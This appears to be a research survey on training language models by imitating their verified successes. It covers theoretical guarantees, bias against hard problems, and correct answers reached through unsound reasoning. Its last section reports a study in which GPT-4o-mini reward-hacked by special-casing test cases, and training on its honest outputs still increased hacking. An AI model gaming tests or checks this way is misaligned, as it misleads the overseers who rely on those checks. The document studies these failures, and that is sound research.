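Exact success conditioning never makes the success rate worse. Russo shows that, at every state, the new policy's chance of success is at least the old one's multiplied by one plus the action-influence. Using the new policy for one action and the old policy afterwards cannot lower the chance of success from any state. Using the new policy for a second action cannot lower it either, and so on until the new policy makes every choice. In the baker's problem, the chance of success at the start is guaranteed to at least double, and the rest of the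 gain comes from the later calculation.

When the method fails, it therefore leaves the policy almost unchanged, and a developer can see this. Using the three-way identity, the developer can estimate the improvement from the distance alone, by comparing the two models' token probabilities along successful attempts already collected. This requires no new attempts or checks, but it does require the full distribution over next tokens, because looking only at the tokens that appear in successful attempts would bias the estimate. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training, where the fine-tuned model only approximates π₊.

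### The link to REINFORCE

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples attempts from the current policy and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Russo shows that when the check is exact, the first step of training on accepted attempts points in the same direction. Its length differs by a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the current success rate, and a developer can correct for this by adjusting the step size.

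The two methods differ from the second step onward, because REINFORCE amounts to success conditioning with new data after every step. Further steps on old data no longer follow the current policy's gradient, but they still move the policy towards π₊, because the old successes define that target. Reusing data this way makes imitation attractive when generating and checking attempts takes much more time or compute than training on them.

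RLVR usually also lowers the probability of failures, but when the check is exact, this gives it no information that imitation lacks. Subtracting a baseline from every reward gives failures negative weights, but the average direction of the update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that the baseline is used to reduce random variation. Failures become informative when the developer has few attempts or reuses old ones.

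### Luck in a random environment

An agent that browses live websites or queries a busy server can't control everything that affects its success. Suppose the server times out in half of all attempts, whatever the agent does. The agent succeeds 90 percent of the time without a time-out and 10 percent of the time with one, so it succeeds half the time overall. Only 10 percent of its successful trajectories then include a time-out. A model trained on these trajectories can copy the agent's actions, but it can't change how often the server times out, so it will still face time-outs in half of its attempts. The training loss therefore gives mistakes in handling time-outs only a fifth of the weight they have in use.

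Russo's guarantee still holds under this kind of randomness if success is what the developer really wants. The new policy is no worse than the old one, but it may be far from the best. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, test a bandit that shows this gap. In one setting, the good lever pays off 90 percent of the time and the bad lever 10 percent, but the data-collecting policy pulls the bad lever 90 percent of the time. Each lever therefore produces half of the successes. Conditioning on success gives a policy that pulls both equally often, which raises the success rate from 18 to 50 percent, well short of the 90 percent from always pulling the good lever. When Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 recorded pulls, filtering for successes produced a policy that favored neither lever.

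*You Can't Count on Luck* reports a similar result in *2048*, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. The agent won if it built a 128 tile, and the training data came from a mixture of a trained player and a random one. The Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from the history and a desired total reward, won at most 57 percent of games, while a method that accounted for luck won 81 percent. The Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than when trained on 5 percent of them.

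Repeated rounds can close such gaps. In Yang and colleagues' bandit, exact second and third rounds would raise the success rate from 50 to 82 and then 89 percent. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, in a broad class of problems, the success rate under exact updates approaches that of the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took, because an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

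For a single decision, Brun and Sun's formula multiplies each action's original probability by its success rate once per round and then rescales. With Russo's two nearly equal levers, the policy would need 230 rounds to choose the better one 99 percent of the time. For single decisions in general, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows only as log(1/ε).

The bound for longer problems is much weaker. It covers problems where a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, and it grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed gap from the best value. If γ is 0.9 and the best initial action in the least promising state is worth 0.5, the exponent is about 98, so the bound for coming within 0.1 of the best value is more than 10⁹⁸ rounds. Real problems may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful estimate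 of how many rounds a developer should run. It also assumes exact updates. With finite samples, a useful but rare action can disappear by chance and never return.

### When success means a high score

The guarantee applies only to the event that the developer conditions on. Many problems have scores instead of successes and failures, and a developer may imitate the trajectories with the highest scores. The bet in the earlier example pays 10 one time in ten, and the safe action always pays 5. If the original policy chooses each half the time, it gets a 10 in 5 percent of attempts and averages 3. A policy that copies only the attempts that paid 10 always bets. Its chance of a 10 doubles, as the guarantee requires, but its average reward falls to 1.

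Aiming for a lower reward is not always enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* describes a game with three actions, which the data-collecting policy chooses equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them also gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. This gamble makes up a third of the records with a reward of 1, so a learner told to achieve that reward gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not correct this, because it would only make the learner's estimate of these proportions more precise.

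Under the paper's theorem, such a learner can reach a goal reliably exactly when, given the history so far, knowing that a trajectory reached the goal provides no information about the environment's random outcomes. The gamble violates this condition because a reward of 1 implies that the gamble succeeded. Ordinary text generation meets it because the environment has no random outcomes.

Small amounts of randomness can also matter. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) bound how far a learner's average score can fall below its target score. The main term in the bound is proportional to ε/α, where ε is the chance that the environment departs from its usual behaviour at a step and α is the share of recorded trajectories with the target score. If only one trajectory in a thousand achieved that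 score, a lucky departure that occurs once in a thousand steps could explain many of the successes.

Russo shows how to avoid the problem when scores lie between 0 and 1. The developer labels each trajectory a success at random, with probability equal to its score. If the rewards in the bet example are divided by 10, a safe action gets the label half the time and a winning bet always gets it. Conditioning on the label makes the policy choose the safe action five times in six, which raises its average reward from 3 to 4.33 on the original scale.

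A threshold can do better than this or much worse. Russo imagines 100 levers that the original policy pulls equally often. Ninety-nine have an average score of 0.5, with most scores near 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually stays close to it. Conditioning on scores above 0.8 works well, because the 0.9 lever passes about 92 percent of the time and a typical 0.5 lever about 30 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, the 0.9 lever passes about 1.5 percent of the time and a typical 0.5 lever about 6.4 percent, so the filter favours the erratic levers and the average score falls.

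The gain relative to random labelling is the product of two factors. The first is how much more sharply the threshold distinguishes between actions, measured by the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences. The second is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the threshold and under the true score. A threshold that distinguishes sharply helps only if this correlation is high enough, and it does harm if the correlation is negative. The same formula applies to any proxy for success, including a flawed verifier.

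Two methods from 2022 try to separate skill from luck before imitating anything. ESPER, the method in *You Can't Count on Luck*, sorts trajectories into groups that reveal as little as possible about the environment's random outcomes. It labels each trajectory with its group's average reward and trains a policy to aim for a high average. In the three-action game, the policy learned to take the sure reward every time.

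Yang and colleagues instead condition the policy on a learned summary of the rest of the trajectory. Training removes any information about random rewards or events from this summary unless the history already contains it. A second model estimates the average reward for each summary, and the agent acts on the summary with the highest estimate it finds. The method was nearly optimal at every setting of their bandit. It also learned reasonable policies on an icy grid where the agent often slipped and the recorded behaviour was poor, while the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation.

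Neither group tested language models. Both methods also need the unsuccessful trajectories, because nobody can calculate the average result of a bet from its wins alone. A developer who has kept only the successes cannot apply either method afterwards.

### Attempts at several goals

Some methods get more from their data by relabelling each attempt with the outcome it achieved. If a robot tries to reach one location but arrives at another, the attempt counts as a success for the second location. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that imitating such data exactly can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data.

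The update has two steps. The first, relabelling, averages the actions the agent took at a state while pursuing different goals. The second, conditioning on the desired goal, favours the actions that tend to reach it. The second step always improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by more. In one example with two goals, the combined update lowered the reward by 13 percent. In a navigation task where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, it learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal after repeated updates, but not to the rare one.

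The size of the effect depends on the data. Eysenbach and colleagues' correction divides out the average policy. Its median improvement was only 3 percent on an existing benchmark, but 149 percent on versions with skewed actions and 62 percent on versions with skewed goals.

The averaging step disappears when there is a single goal and updates are exact. It also has no effect if attempts at different goals never pass through the same state. In ordinary training on verified answers, attempts at different problems never share a state because the problem statement is part of the text. Relabelling a failed attempt as a correct answer to some other problem would bring the averaging back.

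### What real training changes

The guarantee holds for the new policy relative to whatever produced the attempts. In the simplest loop, that is the model itself, sampling tokens as usual. A tree search, a teacher model or a hint produces attempts with different probabilities, so their successes define a different target, which may be harder for the model to learn. Keeping only the shortest success changes the proportions among the solutions, though every training answer is still correct. Pooling all successes also gives more weight to problems the model already solves often.

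Unlimited attempts matter most for long solutions. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, the verifier accepts about one attempt in 1,250. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case where the environment has no randomness, yet the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with their length. Learning from whole trajectories requires at least one attempt with every step right, while methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine good parts of different attempts.

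Fine-tuning also never fits the accepted attempts perfectly. For deterministic text, Russo bounds the resulting difference in success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra loss per attempt compared with the exact success-conditioned policy. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points requires a Δ of at most 0.02, which averages 0.00002 per token over a 1,000-token attempt. The bound is a worst case, and a model can do well with a much looser fit, but a small average loss does not by itself show that the model has kept the exact policy's success rate.

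This bound is the only one of Russo's results that covers finite data or approximate learning, and it applies only to problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. The model uses one set of parameters for every problem, so a change that helps with one can hurt another, and the proof does not rule out a drop in performance on a new kind of problem.

The baker's problem shows that an exact check can still leave a model using an unsound method. After one perfect round, the model answers the problem correctly every time, using the sound method in 60 percent of attempts and doubling the 8 in the other 40. If it uses the two methods in the same proportions on the variant with 4 trays, where only the sound one works, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. This is a large improvement if it previously used the sound method in 15 percent of attempts. Further rounds on the original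 problem cannot raise this rate, because the verifier accepts both methods there. Raising it would require a training problem on which doubling the 8 fails.

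## Which problems enter the training set

Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited attempts, the filter leaves no examples of problems that a model never solves. When attempts are limited, it also removes problems that the model solves occasionally. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the problems divide equally into three groups with acceptance rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.01. The chance that a problem has at least one success is its pass@8:

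| Acceptance rate | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Share of examples, keeping all successes | Share of examples, keeping at most one per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 79% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1% | 4% |

The hardest third of the problems supplies 1 percent of the training examples, or 4 percent if the developer keeps at most one success per problem. Discarding more of the successes on easier problems cannot help much further, because 92 percent of the hardest problems have no successes.

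### What each choice optimises

Fine-tuning on an attempt y moves the parameters along the gradient of log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The acceptance rate p is the sum of π(y) over all accepted attempts. Since the gradient of π(y) is π(y) · ∇log π(y), it follows that:

∇p / p = Σ [π(y) / p] · ∇log π(y)

The sum runs over the accepted attempts, and π(y)/p is the probability of y among the successes. Training on a success therefore moves the model, on average, in the direction ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

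If the developer keeps every success from N attempts, a problem with acceptance rate p contributes Np examples on average, and their combined gradient is Np · ∇p/p = N∇p. The p cancels, so training raises the average acceptance rate, and a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every problem.

If the developer keeps one success at random, the push is [1 − (1 − p)^N] · ∇p/p. The bracketed term is pass@N. It is close to 1 for problems that the model usually solves within N attempts, so the push for these problems is close to ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the overall objective approaches the average of log p as N grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact objective for finite N as pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N. Both papers average over each problem's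 successes, which on average gives the same push as picking one at random.

On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional gains count equally, so going from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as going from 40 to 80 percent. Small gains are weighted by 1/p, the inverse-probability weight from econometrics, so a percentage point gained on a problem with p = 0.01 counts 80 times as much as one gained on a problem with p = 0.8. With only eight attempts, it counts about 6 times as much.

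These formulas describe the first training step, where a data set in which 79 percent of the examples are easy can still give all problems equal weight. Each easy example changes the model less, because the model already writes such solutions most of the time. Over many steps on the same data, a poor fit adds more to the training loss for problems with more examples, so the easy ones have the advantage where problems compete for the same parameters.

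Davis and Recht note that a model able to fit everything would solve every problem under either objective, and they see no reason to prefer the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm by treating the correct final answer as a label, since ordinary supervised learning would maximise the label's log-probability. The paper's RLVR method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, and used attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO. MaxRL also uses the failures to reduce random variation, so this result does not apply to imitating successes alone.

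### How many hard problems disappear

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics solutions written by GPT-3.5 and filtered by an answer check. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The set contained no new solution for 51.1 percent of the hardest problems. The hardest level was the largest in the original training data but supplied only 10.5 percent of the filtered solutions. Because this was distillation, the gaps reflect what GPT-3.5, the teacher model, could solve.

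Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found a similar shift in models trained on their own successes. The four models gained most in the first round and stopped improving after about the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of them did worse than after training on the original solutions. Adding a reference solution for every unsolved problem improved the results but also gave the models reasoning they had not produced themselves, so better balance may explain only part of the gain.

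More recent measurements show the same pattern. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B on its own successful solutions to about 8,000 visual mathematics problems. The problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. When the model attempted each problem 16 times, the easiest level supplied 51.1 percent of the successful solutions and the hardest supplied 1.5 percent.

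Over five rounds, the problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the data. The number of such problems also rises as a model improves, so this growth alone is not evidence of harm. The change in solution length is more worrying. Solutions to the hardest problems were the longest in the first round, but by the fifth they had shrunk by 56.5 percent and were the shortest. More attempts per problem did not prevent the plateau. A model given 16 attempts led one given 4 by 3.89 points after the first round but trailed it by 0.39 after the fifth.

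*AdaSTaR* tracked individual problems through ten rounds of success-only training on a set of science questions. Hard questions appeared in training once or twice, and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six data sets, 72 percent of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B make ten attempts at each of about 8,300 medical questions. It failed every attempt on more than 500 of them. The researchers had already dropped the questions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, answered wrongly, so this count excludes the hardest questions.

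### More attempts for hard problems

A problem with an acceptance rate of 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average to produce one success. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model makes 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 more at those still unsolved, then 100 more at those that remain. By the earlier arithmetic, this raises the chance of solving a problem with a rate of 0.01 at least once from 8 to 68 percent, while a problem with a rate of 0.8 takes only 2.4 attempts on average. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also sets the number of attempts at each task according to how often the agent succeeds.

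Tong and colleagues tested how much changing the number of solutions per problem improves the trained model. They compared three data sets of about 590,000 examples each, all from the same 7-billion-parameter generator. One was an ordinary filtered set. Another had 40 correct solutions for nearly every problem. In the third, the number of solutions rose in proportion to how often the generator failed on the problem, up to 192 for the hardest problems. The sets therefore differed mainly in which problems their examples covered.

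Llama3-8B averaged 35.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the ordinary set, 38.7 percent with equal numbers of solutions per problem, and 39.7 percent with more solutions for harder problems. On MATH alone, its scores were 39.7, 45.3 and 46.6 percent. The average gain was only about one point for Llama3-70B and for a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had little left to learn from the same problems, however many solutions were included.

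The two sets required about 150 million attempts, or roughly 160 days of computing on one A100 chip. A plan that used less computing, and guaranteed just one solution for each hard problem in the ordinary set, barely helped on MATH. A training set can therefore look better than it is when judged by the share of problems with at least one success.

Developers can also rebalance the successes they already have. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) distilled a coding agent from a teacher that succeeded in 36 percent of 17,906 attempts. They observed that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, so they kept at most three successes per task. This reduced the training set from 6,457 to 5,016 examples.

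Guo and colleagues found that such caps do not always help. With 16 attempts per problem, keeping at most four successes raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score from 41.4 to 42.4 percent but lowered InternVL2.5-4B's from 49.6 to 47.9. Repeating successes until every solved problem had 16 examples improved both models, to 42.3 and 51.9 percent. Like keeping one success per problem, repetition gives each solved problem the same weight, but it preserves different solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it increased the hardest level's share of the data from 1.5 to only 6.6 percent, because it could not add problems the model had never solved.

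### Problems at the edge of ability

A fixed budget of attempts may be more useful when spent on problems that the model solves only some of the time. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted problems by the model's accuracy over 100 attempts, labeling them easy above 87.5 percent, hard below 12.5 percent and boundary problems in between. Training Qwen2.5-3B only on easy problems or only on hard ones gave clearly worse results than training on all of them. Training only on boundary problems improved results by 0.2 points over using all problems, and spending the whole budget of attempts on boundary problems improved them further.

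Since 100 attempts per problem would take too much compute in practice, the method first uses three of the eight available attempts on each problem. It estimates difficulty from the answers and from a second model's scores for the reasoning, then moves the remaining attempts to the likely boundary problems. With the same number of attempts, this raised average accuracy over the best alternative for each model by 2.2 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B, 1.4 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

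These experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of accepted and rejected attempts. In HS-STAR, eight attempts at a problem can produce four pairs if half succeed, but none if all succeed or all fail. This need for pairs favours boundary problems. It does not apply to success-only imitation, where a problem solved eight times out of eight supplies eight examples, so boundary problems might have a smaller advantage there.

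### When hard problems do not help

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found that small models can do better when trained without hard problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on either all five levels of MATH or only the three easiest. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 18.7 to 21.5 percent and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 36.6 to 38.4 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47 percent either way.

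The 1.5-billion-parameter model even scored higher on the hardest level when trained without problems from that level (14.9 percent) than when trained with them (12.5 percent). The smaller amount of data does not explain this advantage, because a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set, gave worse results than the full set.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same algorithm. They trained several models on the 10 percent of examples that each base model failed most often, and found gains of up to 47 percent, compared with 3 to 15 percent from easy examples. The models soon solved the easy examples every time, so GRPO got no training signal from them, while the hard ones kept producing both successes and failures.

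Both findings can hold because difficulty depends on the model. Pikus and colleagues ranked problems by the model's own failures, and the model still sometimes succeeded on the selected problems. Yadav and colleagues used MATH's fixed levels, and they think their small models rarely solved problems at the top levels. They expect the result to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, but did not test any. DART-Math avoided this limitation because its generator supplied many correct solutions to problems that the students might rarely have solved alone.

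The usefulness of hard problems also depends on the amount of data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models to imitate supplied solutions and found that, for a given number of examples, problems of intermediate difficulty worked best. As the number grew, easy examples stopped helping sooner than hard ones. This fits the finding in DART-Math that one solution to a hard problem helps little, while many solutions help much more.

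The harm that Yadav and colleagues found may not carry over to success-only imitation. Their reward included credit for formatting, so a group of attempts that all gave wrong answers could still change the model. In success-only imitation, an unsolved problem wastes computing time but adds nothing to the training set.

Giving hard problems more weight in success-only training can also add more flawed reasoning to the training set. If a model sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, these flukes make up a larger share of its successes on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare. *AdaSTaR* reports that favouring hard problems raised the rate of flawed reasoning among accepted attempts by an average of 9 percent across four data sets, as judged by GPT-4o. Its final method therefore includes more easy problems while the model is weak. This method achieved the best accuracy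 on all six benchmarks and used 58.6 percent less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

Flukes also make it hard to judge how well a method recovers unsolved problems. *Learn to Think* (2026) tested restarting from partial solutions on questions that a vision-language model had failed at every attempt. This produced a correct answer for more than 80 percent of such questions in two medical data sets and 37 percent in a geometry set. Both medical sets include yes-or-no questions, which a few more tries will often answer correctly even if the reasoning is no better.

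## What a correct final answer does not reveal

Extra attempts at hard problems also add more correct answers with unsound reasoning, because even an exact check on the final answer does not test the reasoning behind it. A faulty verifier that accepts wrong answers is a separate problem. The soundness of the reasoning is related to whether an answer is accepted but is not recorded in the accepted data, so this is a case of selection on unobservables.

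### How much of the accepted reasoning is sound

Suppose that a share q of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. The other attempts are unsound, and a share g of them reach the right answer anyway. The verifier accepts q + (1 − q)g of all attempts, so the sound share of the accepted ones is:

q / [q + (1 − q)g]

With g at 0.05, this share is 99 percent when q is 0.8 but only 17 percent when q is 0.01. In both cases, the check multiplies the odds that an attempt is sound by 1/g, or 20. The odds rise from 4:1 to 80:1 in the first case and from 1:99 to 20:99 in the second, where there are still about five unsound solutions for every sound one.

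The rate g depends partly on how many answers are possible. This table shows the sound share for several made-up values of q, where g is the success rate of a blind guess in every column except the second:

| Rate of sound reasoning (q) | Integer from 0 to 999 (g = 0.001) | g = 0.05 | Four options (g = 0.25) | Yes or no (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | over 99% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.2 | over 99% | 83% | 50% | 33% |
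| 0.01 | 91% | 17% | 4% | 2% |

More attempts per problem can lower the sound share of the training set by bringing in more hard problems, even though the sound share for each problem stays the same. Suppose half of the problems have a q of 0.8 and half have a q of 0.01, g is 0.05, and the developer keeps one accepted attempt per problem. With 8 attempts per problem, 39 percent of the hard problems enter the training set, and 76 percent of the training examples are sound. With 100 attempts, nearly every hard problem enters, and the sound share falls to 58 percent.

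The effect is worse on problems that the model cannot solve soundly at all. If g is 0.05, such a problem has a 34 percent chance of entering the training set after 8 attempts and a 96 percent chance after 64, always with an unsound solution. The developer would see better coverage of hard problems, with no indication that the added solutions were unsound.

### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a model gets right answers from wrong reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, not success-only imitation, but the answer check has the same blind spot. Four annotators then examined its correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws into six types:

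| Type | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x, say, without checking that x is not zero, and the omission happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
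| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid work, the correct expression suddenly appears | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The model makes an error that the question cancels, such as a wrong sign when only the absolute value counts | 15 |

Some of these flaws would do more harm than others as training data. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 has still mostly learned a useful method, but a student can't learn a method from a miracle step, because nothing before it leads to the answer.

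To look for the source of miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of problems with the other flaws. One of the benchmarks, the AIME competition, has integer answers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6 percent of the time.

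The model therefore often has some access to the answer before it reasons, and a large answer space gives less protection than the table of blind guesses suggests. Mang and colleagues think memorized answers from pre-training probably contribute, but their evidence is a correlation. A model might also narrow down the answer from features of the question.

Larger models made these errors too. The researchers chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The rate of unsound solutions was 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions or current models, because the researchers selected questions that are easy to answer correctly with unsound reasoning, and tested models that were leading in 2025.

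### Rewarding the derivation

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues tested a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, which award up to 10 points for work such as checking conditions and linking steps, without requiring a particular method. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions against these schemes, and its score replaced the right-or-wrong reward.

On AIME 2024, the probability of at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

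Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions, so a model trained towards Gemini's preferences could look better than it is. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Gemini's F1 score, which combines how many flaws a judge finds with how often the flaws it reports are real, was 0.90. The small reward model was much less reliable, at 0.693, and 17.6 percent of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

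Reading a derivation is harder than comparing two answers. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, with labels from 18 experts. One solution uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The answer, 4π, is correct because 2πr and πr² are equal when r is 2.

The experts classified 16.98 percent of the responses as lucky guesses, meaning that the answer was correct but the derivation was flawed. The benchmark keeps only solutions on which a checking model's verdicts differed across eight readings, so the share of lucky guesses among ordinary solutions is probably lower.

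The best verifier on the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 88.56 percent of the solutions correctly. The open model GPT-OSS-120B judged 81.64 percent correctly overall, but only 45.92 percent of the lucky guesses. Qwen3-8B was right on 29.37 percent of the lucky guesses, and CompassVerifier, a model built to check answers, on 4.66 percent.

A check that misses about half of the lucky guesses may still be worth using. If it rejects 46 percent of them and never rejects a sound solution, it lowers the effective rate of lucky guesses, g, from 0.05 to 0.027. For a problem where the rate of sound solutions, q, is 0.01, this raises the share of accepted attempts that are sound from 17 to 27 percent.

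Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of checking the derivation by training an 8-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model with RLVR, each under two different rewards. For one reward, GPT-OSS-120B checked only the answer, and for the other it had to approve both the answer and the derivation. The stricter reward raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.12 to 41.70 percent for the smaller model and from 43.15 to 47.07 percent for the larger one. Both models gained more than 8 points on AIME 2024, but the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.26 to 31.60 percent.

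Verifiers with higher scores on PRIME also produced better models, and the correlations explained over 90 percent of the variation. These correlations come from five verifiers, and the better ones were mostly better at checking final answers too. The comparison with a single verifier is stronger evidence that the derivation check itself matters.

### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning

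Checking only final answers during training can make a model's reasoning sounder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for GRPO, the algorithm that weights each attempt by how its reward compares with its group's average. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer, and the groups are large enough, sound attempts have a positive average weight and unsound attempts a negative one.

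In the earlier example, α is 1, β is 0.05 and sound reasoning has a rate of 0.01. The average weights are then about +4 for sound attempts and −0.04 for unsound ones. However, one unsound attempt in twenty reaches the right answer and gets +4, the same as a sound attempt, while the other nineteen get −0.25. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning in general but strongly encourages the unsound reasoning that reached the right answer.

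Success-only imitation follows the same rule in its first round. The sound share of the accepted attempts is qα / [qα + (1 − q)β], which is greater than q whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between α and β, but in later rounds β can also rise on the training problems. Once every attempt at the baker's problem ends in 16, α and β are equal, and further training on that problem no longer favours the sound method.

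To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct written reasoning (chain of thought). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew, which other researchers had taken as a sign that RLVR teaches no new reasoning. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Many of the correct answers that the base model reached only at large K had flawed derivations.

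The advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the untrained model already solved the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. It was absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems that the training data did not cover.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that were backed by sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, both on questions the original model sometimes solved and on those it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, the rate of correct answers grew faster than the share backed by sound reasoning.

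The judge in all these measurements was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some difficult cases by hand. *PRIME* did not test this judge, but similar-sized models scored low on lucky guesses, which is a reason for caution. If training makes flawed derivations look more polished, a weak judge may rate them as sounder, which would inflate the measured improvement.

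The findings of Mang and colleagues are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues because the two groups made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that a model's reasoning was sounder after training on answers than before. Mang and colleagues found that training on answers leaves many more unsound solutions than training on derivations. Both results come from RLVR, which also makes failed attempts less likely. Nobody has run the same measurements on a model trained only on its successful attempts.

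### Honest programs from a model told to cheat

A correct final answer also may not reveal the inclinations of the model that wrote it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed that training on honest solutions can make a model cheat more. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by *special-casing*, returning a particular output for a particular test input. They counted this as *reward hacking*, which means seeking credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

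To produce the training data, the experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. Under this instruction, it hacked 28 percent of the time. They drew ten attempts per problem and kept one honest attempt if there was one. They used a language model to check for remaining hacks and also inspected the results by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 examples left, with the instruction deleted.

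On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the experimenters left the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest solutions. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. One commenter objected to this comparison because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so that model could have learned to hack when asked rather than unprompted.

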